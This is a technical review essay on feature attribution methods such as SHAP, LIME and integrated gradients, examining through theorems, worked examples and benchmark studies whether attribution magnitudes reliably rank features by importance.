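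*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) misstates the result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP satisfies both. The paper's own theorem is about a different problem, ranking strongly correlated features across models that perform equally well. It shows that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because the same method gives different results for equivalent models.

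### Gradients and repeated trials

Bilodeau and colleagues state that when the nudge $\delta$ is small enough, a gradient-based test distinguishes nearly flat models from steeper ones without error, while complete and linear methods still do no better than chance. But how small $\delta$ must be depends on the model, so the proposition as printed is too strong because it uses one $\delta$ for a whole class of models. For example, $f(t)=0$ and $f(t)=Mt^2$ both have a gradient of zero at $t=0$, but for any fixed nudge, a large enough $M$ makes the output of $Mt^2$ change by as much as one likes.

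*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) responds to the theorem by giving up the distant baseline. The method adds small random noise to the input and measures how much the output's variance shrinks when a feature is held fixed, averaged over groups of features with the Shapley weights. In a linear model, the size of a feature's score is its squared coefficient times the variance of its noise. The score doesn't depend on how far the input lies from the average, so features rank by how far a typical amount of noise in each one moves the output. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover these scores because they add up to a variance instead of a difference in outputs.

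Simply running the model many times also works. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and a user tries $n$ random values within $\delta$, Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test can detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. For $L=1$, a 5% nudge and a 1% change in output, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially when several features must move together: ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, take roughly 20,000 runs to reach 90%.

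### Eight datasets

To test whether the theorem matters for models trained in the ordinary way, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and abalone age) and three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). They trained ten networks per dataset from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test examples on each. For images, they sampled ten pixels at a time.

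One of their tests bears directly on the magnitude assumption because it uses only the size of the attribution. The team took an example, moved one feature through 20 values within 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the variance of the output. They did the same for 100 other examples, and counted the feature as influential if its output variance was above the 80th percentile of the variances for those examples. They then predicted that a feature was influential whenever its attribution exceeded a threshold, and tried 40 thresholds.

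SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both here and in a test of whether raising a feature raises the output. Changing the width of the nudge made little difference. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on the images. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline of minimum values, but neither was reliable.

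These results concern single inputs and small nudges, and part of the failure comes from that choice of effect. Consider $f = x_1 + 2x_2$, with both features uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Their SHAP values have sizes $|x_1|$ and $2|x_2|$. A nudge to $x_2$ always moves the output twice as far as the same nudge to $x_1$, yet $x_1$ has the larger SHAP value at a quarter of all inputs, where $x_2$ is near its mean. Bilodeau and colleagues remark that every method recovers the behaviour of a linear model exactly. That is true if each SHAP value is divided by the feature's distance from its mean, but a test based on size alone skips that step. Averaged over all inputs, the sizes are in the right order, at 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

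The test is also stricter than the magnitude assumption for single inputs, because it applies one threshold to all 20 examples. A method could order the features correctly within every example and still do badly if its scores were larger for some examples than for others. This strictness is fair when scores are averaged over inputs, since they then need to be comparable across inputs. But the experiments do not show how well mean absolute SHAP ranks features by their average effect.

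### Are the bad cases typical?

A natural reply to the theorem is that it concerns the worst model in a class, while training may rarely produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues anticipate this and prove a result about an average model. They take functions of one variable,

$$f(x) = a x^n - x,$$

draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and compare the sign of the attribution at $x=1$ with the sign of the slope there. If the average of $X^n$ over the baseline lies between one half and 1, they report, the signs disagree for between 25% and 50% of the functions.

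The signs depend on more than that condition, though. The slope is $an-1$. Completeness makes the attribution

$$a\,(1-\mathbb{E}[X^n]) - (1-\mathbb{E}[X]),$$

which also contains the plain average of $X$. Let $n=2$ and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal odds. The slope is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when $a$ exceeds 2.78, so the signs disagree for 31% of the functions. Now let the baseline always be 0.8. The average of $X^2$ is still 0.64, as the proposition requires, but the attribution turns positive at 0.56 and the signs disagree for only 2% of the functions. So failures do not need a contrived model, but how common they are depends heavily on the baseline.

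This calculation concerns the sign of a score. It can't show how often larger scores go with larger effects, because each function has only one feature. The networks trained on real data are a better answer to the reply, since nobody designed them to fail and the results of the size test were still near chance.

### When a zero average hides a feature

Bhattacharjee and colleagues study whether a researcher can drop a feature because its mean absolute SHAP value is small, which requires less of the averaged scores than ranking features does. Their ring example shows that a small value is not enough to justify this, since a feature in it has a SHAP value of zero at every data point even though the output changes with that feature. They found the example's outputs by linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many linear conditions at once.

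A version with four data points is small enough to check by hand. Let the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) be equally common, and let

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1\,(1-4x_2^2).$$

At all four points the output equals $x_1$. To find the SHAP values at (1, 0), start from the average output, which is 0. If only $x_1=1$ is known, SHAP draws $x_2$ from the data. Half of the time $x_2$ is 0 and the output is 1. The other half, $x_2$ is 1 or −1 and the output is −3, so the average is −1. If only $x_2=0$ is known, the average is 0, and with both known the output is 1. Therefore

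$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(-1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12\big(1-(-1)\big)=1.$$

The same steps give $\phi_1=0$ at the other three points. SHAP assigns all the credit to $x_2$, although someone looking only at the data would say the output is $x_1$. This mismatch comes from mixed points such as (1, 1), which never occur in the data but give SHAP its value of −3.

### Shuffling the columns

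Bhattacharjee and colleagues fix the average by including these mixed points. In their method, a researcher shuffles each column of the data separately before running SHAP. This keeps each feature's distribution but removes the links between features, so any combination of their values can occur. In the four-point example, the SHAP value of $x_1$ over the shuffled data is $-2x_1x_2^2$. Its mean absolute value is 0.5, the same as for $x_2$, so $x_1$ no longer looks unimportant.

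They prove that this works in general. If a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point that shuffling can produce, then the model's output never depends on that feature at any of those points, and the reverse also holds. For averages that are small but not zero, they give a bound. Suppose the model has $d$ features and its outputs lie between 0 and 1, and suppose a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$. Then some function $g$ that ignores the feature satisfies

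$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big] < d^2\varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over shuffled data.

A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way to approximate SHAP values. KernelSHAP fits a linear regression to the model's outputs on randomly chosen groups of known features, so its bound has an extra term for the error from using a finite sample. The bound doesn't require KernelSHAP's results to be close to the true SHAP values, which is useful because nobody had proved how close they are.

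With ten features and an average of 0.01, the bound is $10^2 \times 0.01 = 1$. This is uninformative because the outputs lie between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. The table shows how small the average must be for the bound to be informative, and for it to guarantee a typical error of 0.1 (a mean squared error of 0.01). The feature counts of 48 and 79 match those in the physiological age and mortality studies.

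| Number of features | Average below which the bound beats a constant guess | Average that guarantees a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 48 | 0.00011 | 0.0000043 |
| 79 | 0.00004 | 0.0000016 |

The bound is loose partly because the proof replaces the average squared SHAP value with the average absolute value, which is at least as large when all values lie between −1 and 1. If a feature has a SHAP value of size 0.01 at every input, its average square is 0.0001, and using squares lowers the bound for ten features from 1 to 0.01. If its SHAP value is 1 for one input in a hundred and zero otherwise, the average square is 0.01 and the bound stays at 1.

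The factor $d^2$ allows for interactions among all $d$ features at once. Since SHAP splits an interaction among $s$ features equally, each feature's part has only $1/s^2$ of the interaction's variance. When features are independent, as they are after shuffling, the parts of the model add up without overlap. If $V_i$ is the smallest mean squared error of any function that ignores feature $i$, and that feature takes part in interactions among at most $k$ features, then

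$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_i^2] \;\le\; V_i \;\le\; k^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_i^2].$$

In a model with nothing beyond two-way interactions, the factor is therefore 4, however many features it has.

### Discarding is easier than ranking

The bound of Bhattacharjee and colleagues supports dropping a feature but not ranking the features that remain, because it is only an upper limit on how much the model would lose. If two features have limits of 0.01 and 0.1, the one with the higher limit may still be less important.

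The two-sided inequality guarantees that feature $i$ matters more than feature $j$, as measured by $V$, if its root-mean-square SHAP value is more than $k$ times as large, where $k$ refers to the interactions of feature $j$. In the earlier model $x_1x_2+0.6x_3$, the SHAP values of $x_3$ are only 1.2 times as large as those of $x_1$, less than the required factor of 2, and $x_1$ in fact has the larger $V$. Many neighbouring bars in a SHAP bar chart also differ by less than a factor of 2.

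The guarantee also applies to the shuffled data. In the four-point example, each real point makes up a quarter of the original data but only an eighth of the shuffled data, so the mean squared error on the original data could be twice the bound. When features are strongly correlated, realistic combinations can make up a far smaller part of the shuffled data, and a function that is accurate on average over the shuffled data may be inaccurate on the realistic combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features, but they offer the shuffling step to people who use it for this anyway.

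### Credit for features a prediction does not use

In the ring example, a feature that matters scores zero. Amoukou and Brunel make the opposite complaint, that SHAP and LIME credit irrelevant features even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. This seems to contradict a basic rule of Shapley values, that a player who never changes any group's payoff receives nothing. Under that rule, a feature the model never uses must have a SHAP value of zero.

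An exact definition of "irrelevant" resolves the contradiction. Amoukou and Brunel consider models that divide the input space into box-shaped regions and apply a different linear formula in each. They call a feature locally irrelevant if its coefficient is zero in the region containing the input, and globally irrelevant if the borders between regions don't depend on it. A feature can meet both conditions and still have a large coefficient in another region, which is why $x_3$ had a nonzero SHAP value in the earlier model with a switch.

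Their formula for the SHAP value confirms this. For feature $l$, each region $k$ contributes

$$\Big(\frac{\mathbb{1}[x_l\in A_{l,k}]}{P(X_l\in A_{l,k})}-1\Big)\,(\dots)\;+\;a_{l,k}\,(\dots),$$

where $A_{l,k}$ is the range of the feature within the region and $a_{l,k}$ is its coefficient there. If the feature draws no borders, its range in every region is unrestricted, the fraction equals 1, and the term before the plus sign vanishes. If its coefficient is also zero in every region, nothing remains and the SHAP value is exactly zero. The rule about unused features holds. The theorem shows that a feature the model uses somewhere can receive credit for a prediction that made no use of it.

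The evidence for LIME comes from simulations rather than a theorem. In one simulated model, two features have a coefficient of zero in both regions, so the model never uses them, yet LIME gives them nonzero coefficients. LIME fits its linear model to a random sample, so an unused feature can get a small coefficient by chance. With independent features and LIME's usual weighting, that coefficient would shrink to zero as the sample grew. The error can persist in larger samples if the model uses a feature only on the other side of a nearby border between regions, because LIME's sample may include points from that side.

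Amoukou and Brunel also measured how often each method finds the right features. Their simplest model outputs $x_1+x_2$ when $x_6$ is at most zero and $x_3+x_4$ otherwise, with all features uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Excluding $x_6$, they checked how many of the two features in use ranked in a method's top two. They report 41% for SHAP, 53% for LIME and 50% for a ranking that is the same for every input. Their own method scored 97%. It retrains the model without each feature, records how much the error on each input rises, groups inputs with similar increases and gives each input its group's average.

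The figure for SHAP is hard to reconcile with exact SHAP values. By the reasoning used for the switch model, a feature's SHAP value is 0.75 times its own value if it is in use and 0.25 times its own value if it is not. If the top two places go only to these four features, about 80% of those places should go to features in use. SHAP does credit the wrong features for some predictions, but the calculation suggests that this happens much less often than reported in the experiment.

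### Gradients and shares of variance

Engineers who study simulations of physical systems faced the question of averaged scores before machine learning researchers did. They often measure a feature's total effect on variance, interactions included. Estimating this directly takes a great many runs of the model. The mean squared gradient is cheaper:

$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big].$$

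In *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) note that reverse-mode differentiation finds the gradients for all features at once, with at most four to six times as much computation as running the model.

A theorem connects the two quantities. For independent features distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, prove that

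$$S_i^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2 D},$$

where $D$ is the variance of the output and $S_i^{\text{tot}}$ is the feature's total effect as a share of it. To prove this, hold all the other features fixed and look at the output as a function of feature $i$ alone. A function can't move far from its average without a slope. On an interval of length 1, its variance is at most its mean squared slope divided by $\pi^2$, and half of a sine wave reaches that limit exactly. Averaging over the other features gives the theorem.

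If a feature is normally distributed, its variance $\sigma_i^2$ replaces $1/\pi^2$. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extends the result to a much wider class of distributions. The cap's usefulness depends on the constant, as *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) stresses. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) generalises the cap by weighting slopes differently across a feature's range.

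A feature whose mean squared gradient is close to zero contributes almost nothing to the variance of the output, so a researcher can fix it at a typical value. The corresponding guarantee for averaged SHAP values includes a factor that grows with the number of features, but this one does not.

But a cap is not an order. Take

$$f = 0.1\sin(20\pi x_1) + x_2$$

with both features uniform between 0 and 1. The feature $x_1$ makes the output ripple quickly by a small amount, and $x_2$ moves it slowly across a wide range.

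| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared gradient | 19.7 | 1 |
| Cap on variance | 2.0 | 0.101 |
| Actual variance | 0.005 | 0.083 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.064 | 0.25 |

The gradient ranks $x_1$ first by a factor of about 20, while variance ranks $x_2$ first by a factor of about 17. Both caps are valid, but the cap for $x_1$ is 400 times too high and the cap for $x_2$ is only 1.2 times too high. Averaging the gradient's absolute value instead of its square gives 4 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ still ranks first. The gradient's ranking is correct for very small changes to the inputs. SHAP gives the same ranking as variance in this model because it compares each value with the average rather than with nearby values.

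Sobol’ and Kucherenko give a counterexample with four features:

$$f=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big(x_i-\tfrac12\big)+50\,\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big)\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big)^5.$$

$x_1$ and $x_2$ have equal total effects, each 28.9% of the variance. But their mean squared gradients are 1.22 and 3.26, and the value for $x_2$ is larger than the other three features' values combined. The fifth power concentrates the slope near the ends of $x_2$'s range, where squaring magnifies it.

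If every cap is too high by the same factor, the caps still rank the features correctly. For one standard test function, Sobol' and Kucherenko find that the ratio of mean squared gradient to variance is 48 for every feature, which makes every cap almost five times too high but leaves the features in the right order. In another test, with 15 normally distributed features, the caps exceeded the true shares by between 0% and 26%, so when two features' caps differed by more than 26%, the feature with the higher cap also had the larger true share.

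One of their theorems can guarantee a ranking. If the size of a feature's slope stays between $c$ and $C$, its total effect on variance lies between $c^2/12$ and $C^2/12$. In the model $3x_1+x_1^2+x_2+\tfrac12x_2^2$, the slope for $x_1$ runs from 3 to 5 and the slope for $x_2$ from 1 to 2. The variance due to $x_1$ is then at least 0.75 and the variance due to $x_2$ at most 0.33, so $x_1$ must rank first. The guarantee requires that the features' slope ranges over the whole input space don't overlap. Kucherenko and Iooss expect the two rankings to be similar only for linear and nearly linear models. In a neural network, the slope for most features passes through zero somewhere, which makes the lower limit zero and removes the guarantee.

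## Simulated data with known effects

A feature ranking can be wrong because the attribution method is inaccurate, because its baseline does not suit the effect of interest, or because the model has learned something other than the true relationship in the data. Simulation helps separate these causes because the experimenter writes the formula that generates the data and so knows every feature's true effect.

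*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) isolates an error that comes from the attribution method LIME. The simulated data had ten features with evenly spaced coefficients. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 inputs. When they narrowed the range of the coefficients from 0.4 to 1 down to 0.8 to 1, LIME's top features changed more from run to run. The model and the input stayed the same across runs, so only LIME's random sampling can explain the changes.

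In another simulation, *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) used three informative features and seven redundant ones. When the redundant features contained little noise, LIME's top three matched the random forest's own ranking much better than they matched the three informative features. The forest had come to rely on the redundant features, so LIME's list was largely right about the model even though it was wrong about which features were informative. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by building models by hand, since a trained model may not follow the formula behind its data.

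Even when the formula behind the data is known, "true importance" can be defined in several ways. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calculates four versions of it for the same simulated data. For example, a proxy, which only carries information about other features, has zero importance once those features are known but can have considerable importance on its own. The definition can also favour a particular method. For its nonlinear data, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) defines the true attribution as the true slope times the input, and the method it proposes refines gradient times input.

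### How the baseline changes a ranking

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) used simulation to ask why attribution methods so often rank features differently, as Krishna and colleagues had found. They generated outcomes from

$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\, g(X_j) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $g$ is a straight line, a line with bends or a function with jumps. The features were independent. Some were normally distributed, with means between −2 and 2 and variances near 1, and others were categories. They trained neural networks on these data and sorted the attribution methods by what a score measures.

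| Group | Examples | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Slope of the output |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient times input | Contribution compared with a built-in baseline, usually zero |
| Reference-based | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Contribution compared with a baseline the user picks |
| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | Contribution compared with an average over many baselines |

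DeepSHAP and expected gradients approximate SHAP values by averaging DeepLIFT scores or integrated gradients over many baselines.

One of their simulated outcomes was $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same coefficient and the same spread, but $X_1$ has a mean of 0 and $X_2$ a mean of 2. If a network learned the formula exactly, its mean absolute integrated gradients would be 0.80 for $X_1$ and 2.02 for $X_2$ with a baseline of zero, and 0.80 for both with the feature means as the baseline. The zero baseline correctly ranks $X_2$ above $X_1$ for the effect of setting a feature to zero. That ranking is wrong for adding one unit to a feature or replacing its value with another input's, because each of these changes has an equally large effect, on average, for both features.

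Preprocessing matters for the same reason. Many researchers rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With this scaling, most methods outside the gradient group tracked the true contributions of linear features closely. Without it, methods with a zero baseline became less accurate and less consistent, especially for the bent and jumping functions. Using the feature means as the baseline largely corrected this. Numbering the categories 1, 2, 3 and so on also made the zero-baseline methods perform worse, because zero then lies outside the data.

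Koenen and Wright measured accuracy separately for each feature by correlating its true contribution $\beta_j g(x_j)$ with its attribution across 1,000 test inputs. Gradients did badly, with correlations around zero for continuous features. This is expected because the slope of a linear feature is the same at every input, so it can't rise and fall with the contribution.

In a second experiment, four features each had a coefficient of 0.1, 0.4 or 1. The reference-based and Shapley-based methods tracked the true contributions well, and the Shapley-based ones did best on the weaker features. In the linear case, little of the remaining attribution error can come from how well the networks were trained, because they explained 81% of the variance in outcomes and the noise limits any model to about 82%.

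However, these high correlations do not support the magnitude assumption, because doubling every score of one feature leaves its correlation with the truth unchanged but can move that feature from second place to first. Koenen and Wright also consider rankings by size within a single input unsuitable for deciding whether one feature is more important than another.

They conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods. The simulations support this only for additive models with independent features, because they include no others. In the earlier model $x_1x_2 + 0.6x_3$, SHAP and the gradient rank the features differently because SHAP splits the interaction between two features, not because of a difference in baselines.

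### Separating relevant features from irrelevant ones

Koenen and Wright also tested whether attribution rankings could recover global importance. They simulated 20 features, only 10 of which affected the outcome. For each test input, they compared the 10 features with the largest absolute attributions to the 10 that affected the outcome. They scored the match with F1, which here equals the share of correct picks, so random picks would average 0.5. They averaged this score over 1,000 inputs and 500 repetitions.

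The gradient had failed the correlation test, but it separated the two groups almost perfectly for linear and categorical features, even with little training data. DeepSHAP did better still for nonlinear features and large samples. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a single baseline did clearly worse, although they had nearly matched the Shapley-based methods in the correlation test.

A contribution score can rank features less accurately than a slope here. Suppose a network has learned a slope of 1 for a relevant feature and, by mistake, a slope of 0.1 for an irrelevant one, and both features follow a standard normal distribution. The gradient always ranks the relevant feature higher. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero rank it lower for about 6% of inputs, where the relevant feature is very close to zero. Both the network's mistake and the baseline contribute to these errors.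 If the network had learned a slope of exactly zero for the irrelevant feature, integrated gradients would never rank that feature higher.

Averaging the absolute attributions before ranking would correct the order in this example, since the means are 0.80 and 0.08. Koenen and Wright ranked first and averaged afterwards, so their test is harsher than the usual bar chart. But it is easier in one respect, because it checks only whether a feature matters at all, not which of two relevant features matters more.

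### Explaining a formula directly

In most of their tests, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?*, had each method explain a randomly generated formula instead of a trained model, which could differ from the truth. The 2,000 formulas had between 2 and 1,024 features, including some that the formula did not use, and interactions of up to three features. Each formula is a sum of terms, and a term's value at a given input is its true contribution to the output.

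A method that gives one score per feature doesn't score interactions separately. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore added up the scores of all the features that share terms and compared the total with the true total. They measured the error partly by cosine distance, which is 0 when the scores and the true contributions are in the same proportions and 1 when they are unrelated.

Every method's errors grew with the number of features and with the number and size of the interactions. SHAP had the smallest errors. LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the harder formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP, and it seemed to improve with more features only because of these failures.

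By completeness, the exact SHAP values of the features in a group add up to the group's true contribution minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer added that average back. They approximated the SHAP values with KernelSHAP and summarised the background data as 100 points. SHAP's errors must therefore come from the approximation or from the average, not from the definition of SHAP values. The growth in error with more features is much stronger evidence about how hard SHAP values are to compute than about what they mean.

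Adding up scores also hides the ranking problem from the earlier small models. In $x_1x_2 + 0.6x_3$, the SHAP values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ sum exactly to the interaction, so this benchmark would record no error, even though SHAP ranks the features in the reverse order of the effects of flipping them. The benchmark measures contributions to a model's output at single inputs, and a method can get these right but still rank the effects wrongly.

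Carmichael and Scheirer then trained additive models on real data about house prices, reoffending, credit and handwritten digits. SHAP's average cosine distance was at most 0.003 on the three tabular datasets and 0.049 on the digits. LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. Some methods traced the shape of a feature's contribution correctly but shifted it up or down by a constant. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that such a shift matters when people rank features by their scores.

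### Changing a feature and everything it causes

In all these simulations, changing one feature doesn't change the others. When some features cause others, changing one may change the features it causes, which then affect the model's output as well. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts integrated gradients to this situation. The method needs a graph of which features cause which. A feature's attribution then includes both its direct effect on the output and its effect through the features it causes.

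Their main benchmark measures effects on a model's output, but the changes take place in a simulated world. They generated random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features and trained a linear model on the simulated data. A feature's true effect is how much the model's expected output changes when they set the feature to its current value instead of its baseline value and let the features that depend on it change too. For each of 100 inputs, they computed the rank correlation between these effects and the attributions.

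Michiels and colleagues report a near-perfect correlation for their method on root features, which are features without causes of their own. The correlation was slightly lower for causal Shapley values, an earlier method that also uses the graph, and much lower for ordinary integrated gradients. The new method also had the highest correlation when they included all the features.

A three-feature example shows why the result is strongest for root features. Let the model be $x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3$, where $x_2$ copies $x_1$ unless someone intervenes on $x_2$. All three inputs are 1, and the baseline is zero.

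| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing one model input | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect of changing the feature in the simulated world | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ordinary integrated gradients match the first row exactly, so their poor benchmark result does not mean they are wrong about the model. Causal integrated gradients match the second row for the root features $x_1$ and $x_3$. But they give $x_2$ a score of zero because $x_1$ receives all the credit for the value of $x_2$. This ranks $x_2$ below $x_3$, although the effect of $x_2$ is twice as large. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate features in the middle of a causal chain. They also advise against using it to debug a model, since it can credit a feature that the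 model never uses.

A second benchmark tests only whether attributions identify causes within a simulation. Michiels and colleagues simulated cells with 48 transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off), 2,000 target genes and 500 background genes that play no part in the cells' development. They trained a network to predict how far each cell had developed, then checked whether the attributions ranked the factors driving the simulation near the top. Their method scored 97.8 on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 100 is the best possible one. Reversing half of the links among the driving factors in the graph they supplied lowered the score to 61.8, while adding false links among those factors hardly changed it.

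### Effects on a simulated outcome

*CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026) measures effects on an outcome, such as how long someone stays unemployed, rather than on a model's output. Its Causal Attribution Score divides the effect of several actions among them. In the simulated data, a person might or might not receive each of three actions, and a formula gave the outcome for each of the eight combinations. The true attribution of each action was its Shapley value, computed from these outcomes rather than from predictions.

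The Causal Attribution Score converts these values into shares that sum to one for each person. Georgiades and Varnava estimated the outcomes with a random forest and compared three ways of computing the shares.

| Method | Average error in the shares | Largest action identified |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Attribution Score | 0.107 | 80.3% |
| Each action's effect on its own | 0.173 | 77.5% |
| Same average shares for everybody | 0.213 | 76.2% |

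The score's advantage over measuring each action on its own came from interactions between actions. In a separate experiment, the gap in error was 0.091 when interactions were strong and disappeared when there were none. But the benchmark uses Shapley values as the true effects. If two actions work only in combination, each has no effect alone, but the Shapley formula gives each half of the joint effect. Measuring each action on its own would give zero, which the benchmark would count as an error even though it is the correct effect for a person who receives only that action. Identifying the action with the largest true value was also fairly easy, since naming the same action for everyone was correct for 76% of people.

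Georgiades and Varnava propose two ways of averaging over people, which can rank actions in opposite orders. Suppose one action changes the outcome by 10 for one person in ten and does nothing for the rest, while another changes it by 0.5 for everybody. Calculating each action's share of the effect for each person, then averaging those shares, gives the rare action 10% and the common one 90%. Adding up the sizes of the effects across people before calculating shares gives the rare action 67%. The usual mean absolute attribution ranks features the same way as the second method.

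They also applied their approach to a real experiment in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th in SHAP's ranking of features for predicting the length of unemployment, but 2nd among the features that explained differences in the bonus's estimated effect. The true ranking is unknown, but the two rankings concern different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

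### Do trained models resemble the simulations?

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) explains that researchers cannot simply repeat these tests on ordinary data, because a classifier that recognises birds may also rely on the background. An outline of the bird is therefore not a reliable record of what the model used. The paper instead places simple shapes on pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The BlockMNIST image set also puts the informative part of each picture in a known place. Both designs remove the shortcuts that a model might learn from real photographs, so researchers know which part of the image the model used.

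Carmichael and Scheirer argue that methods which fail on additive formulas should not be expected to succeed on ordinary neural networks, which contain more interactions. This is plausible, but their random formulas included tangents, logarithms and divisions, whose values can grow enormously near certain points, so the formulas may have been harder to explain than many trained models. For one formula that divides by a feature, SHAP's cosine distance was 0.49, far above its results on the models trained on real tables. Those models were additive by design, however, so SHAP's success on them may not carry over to networks without that restriction.

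A compromise is to keep real features and simulate only the outcome. *φ-Table* does this for several data sets, which preserves the correlations that Koenen and Wright left out. It trains a random forest on the simulated outcomes and checks how well a simple linear summary recovers the forest's behaviour. The summary was often accurate but noticeably less so on the Californian housing data, even though all the simulated outcomes had the same kinds of components. Results from one simulation may therefore not hold for other features, let alone for a real outcome.

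Michiels and colleagues faced this problem when they moved from simulated cells to real blood cells, some treated with interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response. At least 94% of the top ten genes from ordinary integrated gradients differed in activity between treated and untreated cells, compared with 34% to 52% for their own method. But their method was better at finding the transcription factors that respond to the treatment. Since nobody knows each gene's true effect in these cells, neither comparison can establish which ranking is right.

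## Removing highly scored inputs from image and text classifiers

No formula gives the true effect of each pixel or word on the output of a network trained on photographs or reviews, but researchers can test attributions by deleting inputs. In a deletion test, they rank the inputs of one prediction by attribution, remove them starting with the highest, and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If larger attributions mean larger effects, removing the top-ranked inputs should lower the probability more than removing the same number at random. The best-known deletion tests date from 2018 to 2021 and used image and text classifiers that are small by current standards.

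### Retraining on masked images

The output can fall after a deletion because the missing pixels mattered, or because the network never saw images with missing pixels in training and responds badly to them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and it classified 76.7% of test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, which shows that most of the information was still there and the first network couldn't use it.

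Their method, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore retrains after each deletion. They compute attributions for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch, and measure its accuracy. If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet and two smaller collections, one of birds and one of food, which required 540 modified datasets. They repeated every training run five times.

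Like any test that retrains, ROAR has the drawback of measuring the accuracy of a new network instead of the effect on the old one. The problem shows up in a simulation that Hooker and colleagues offer in favour of retraining, in which four of 16 features carry information about the label. They deleted the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made a useless ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. However, the formula for the data gives all 16 features a shared source of noise, so a linear model uses the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. Deleting them therefore does damage the original model, while a new model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. Retraining is the right way to test whether features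 are needed to predict the label, but it doesn't show what the original model does with them.

### Worse than random, until the signs are dropped

ROAR became known for showing that deleting the pixels with the highest gradients or integrated gradients hurt accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. This held on all three image collections at every level of deletion.

This is weaker evidence against the magnitude assumption than it seems, because these rankings kept the sign of each score. A pixel with a large negative gradient ranked last, although a small change to it affects the output as much as the same change to a pixel with an equally large positive gradient. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, so that only size counted, the same methods did slightly better than random, which is still poor for methods with access to the whole network.

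They also ran the test in reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and deleting the rest. Removing the top 90% is the same as keeping the bottom 10%, so their ImageNet results let us compare the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels in each ranking.

| Ranking | Accuracy with only the top 10% of pixels | Accuracy with only the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| Gradient, with sign | 67.6% | 66.8% |
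| Integrated gradients, with sign | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.3% | 11.1% |
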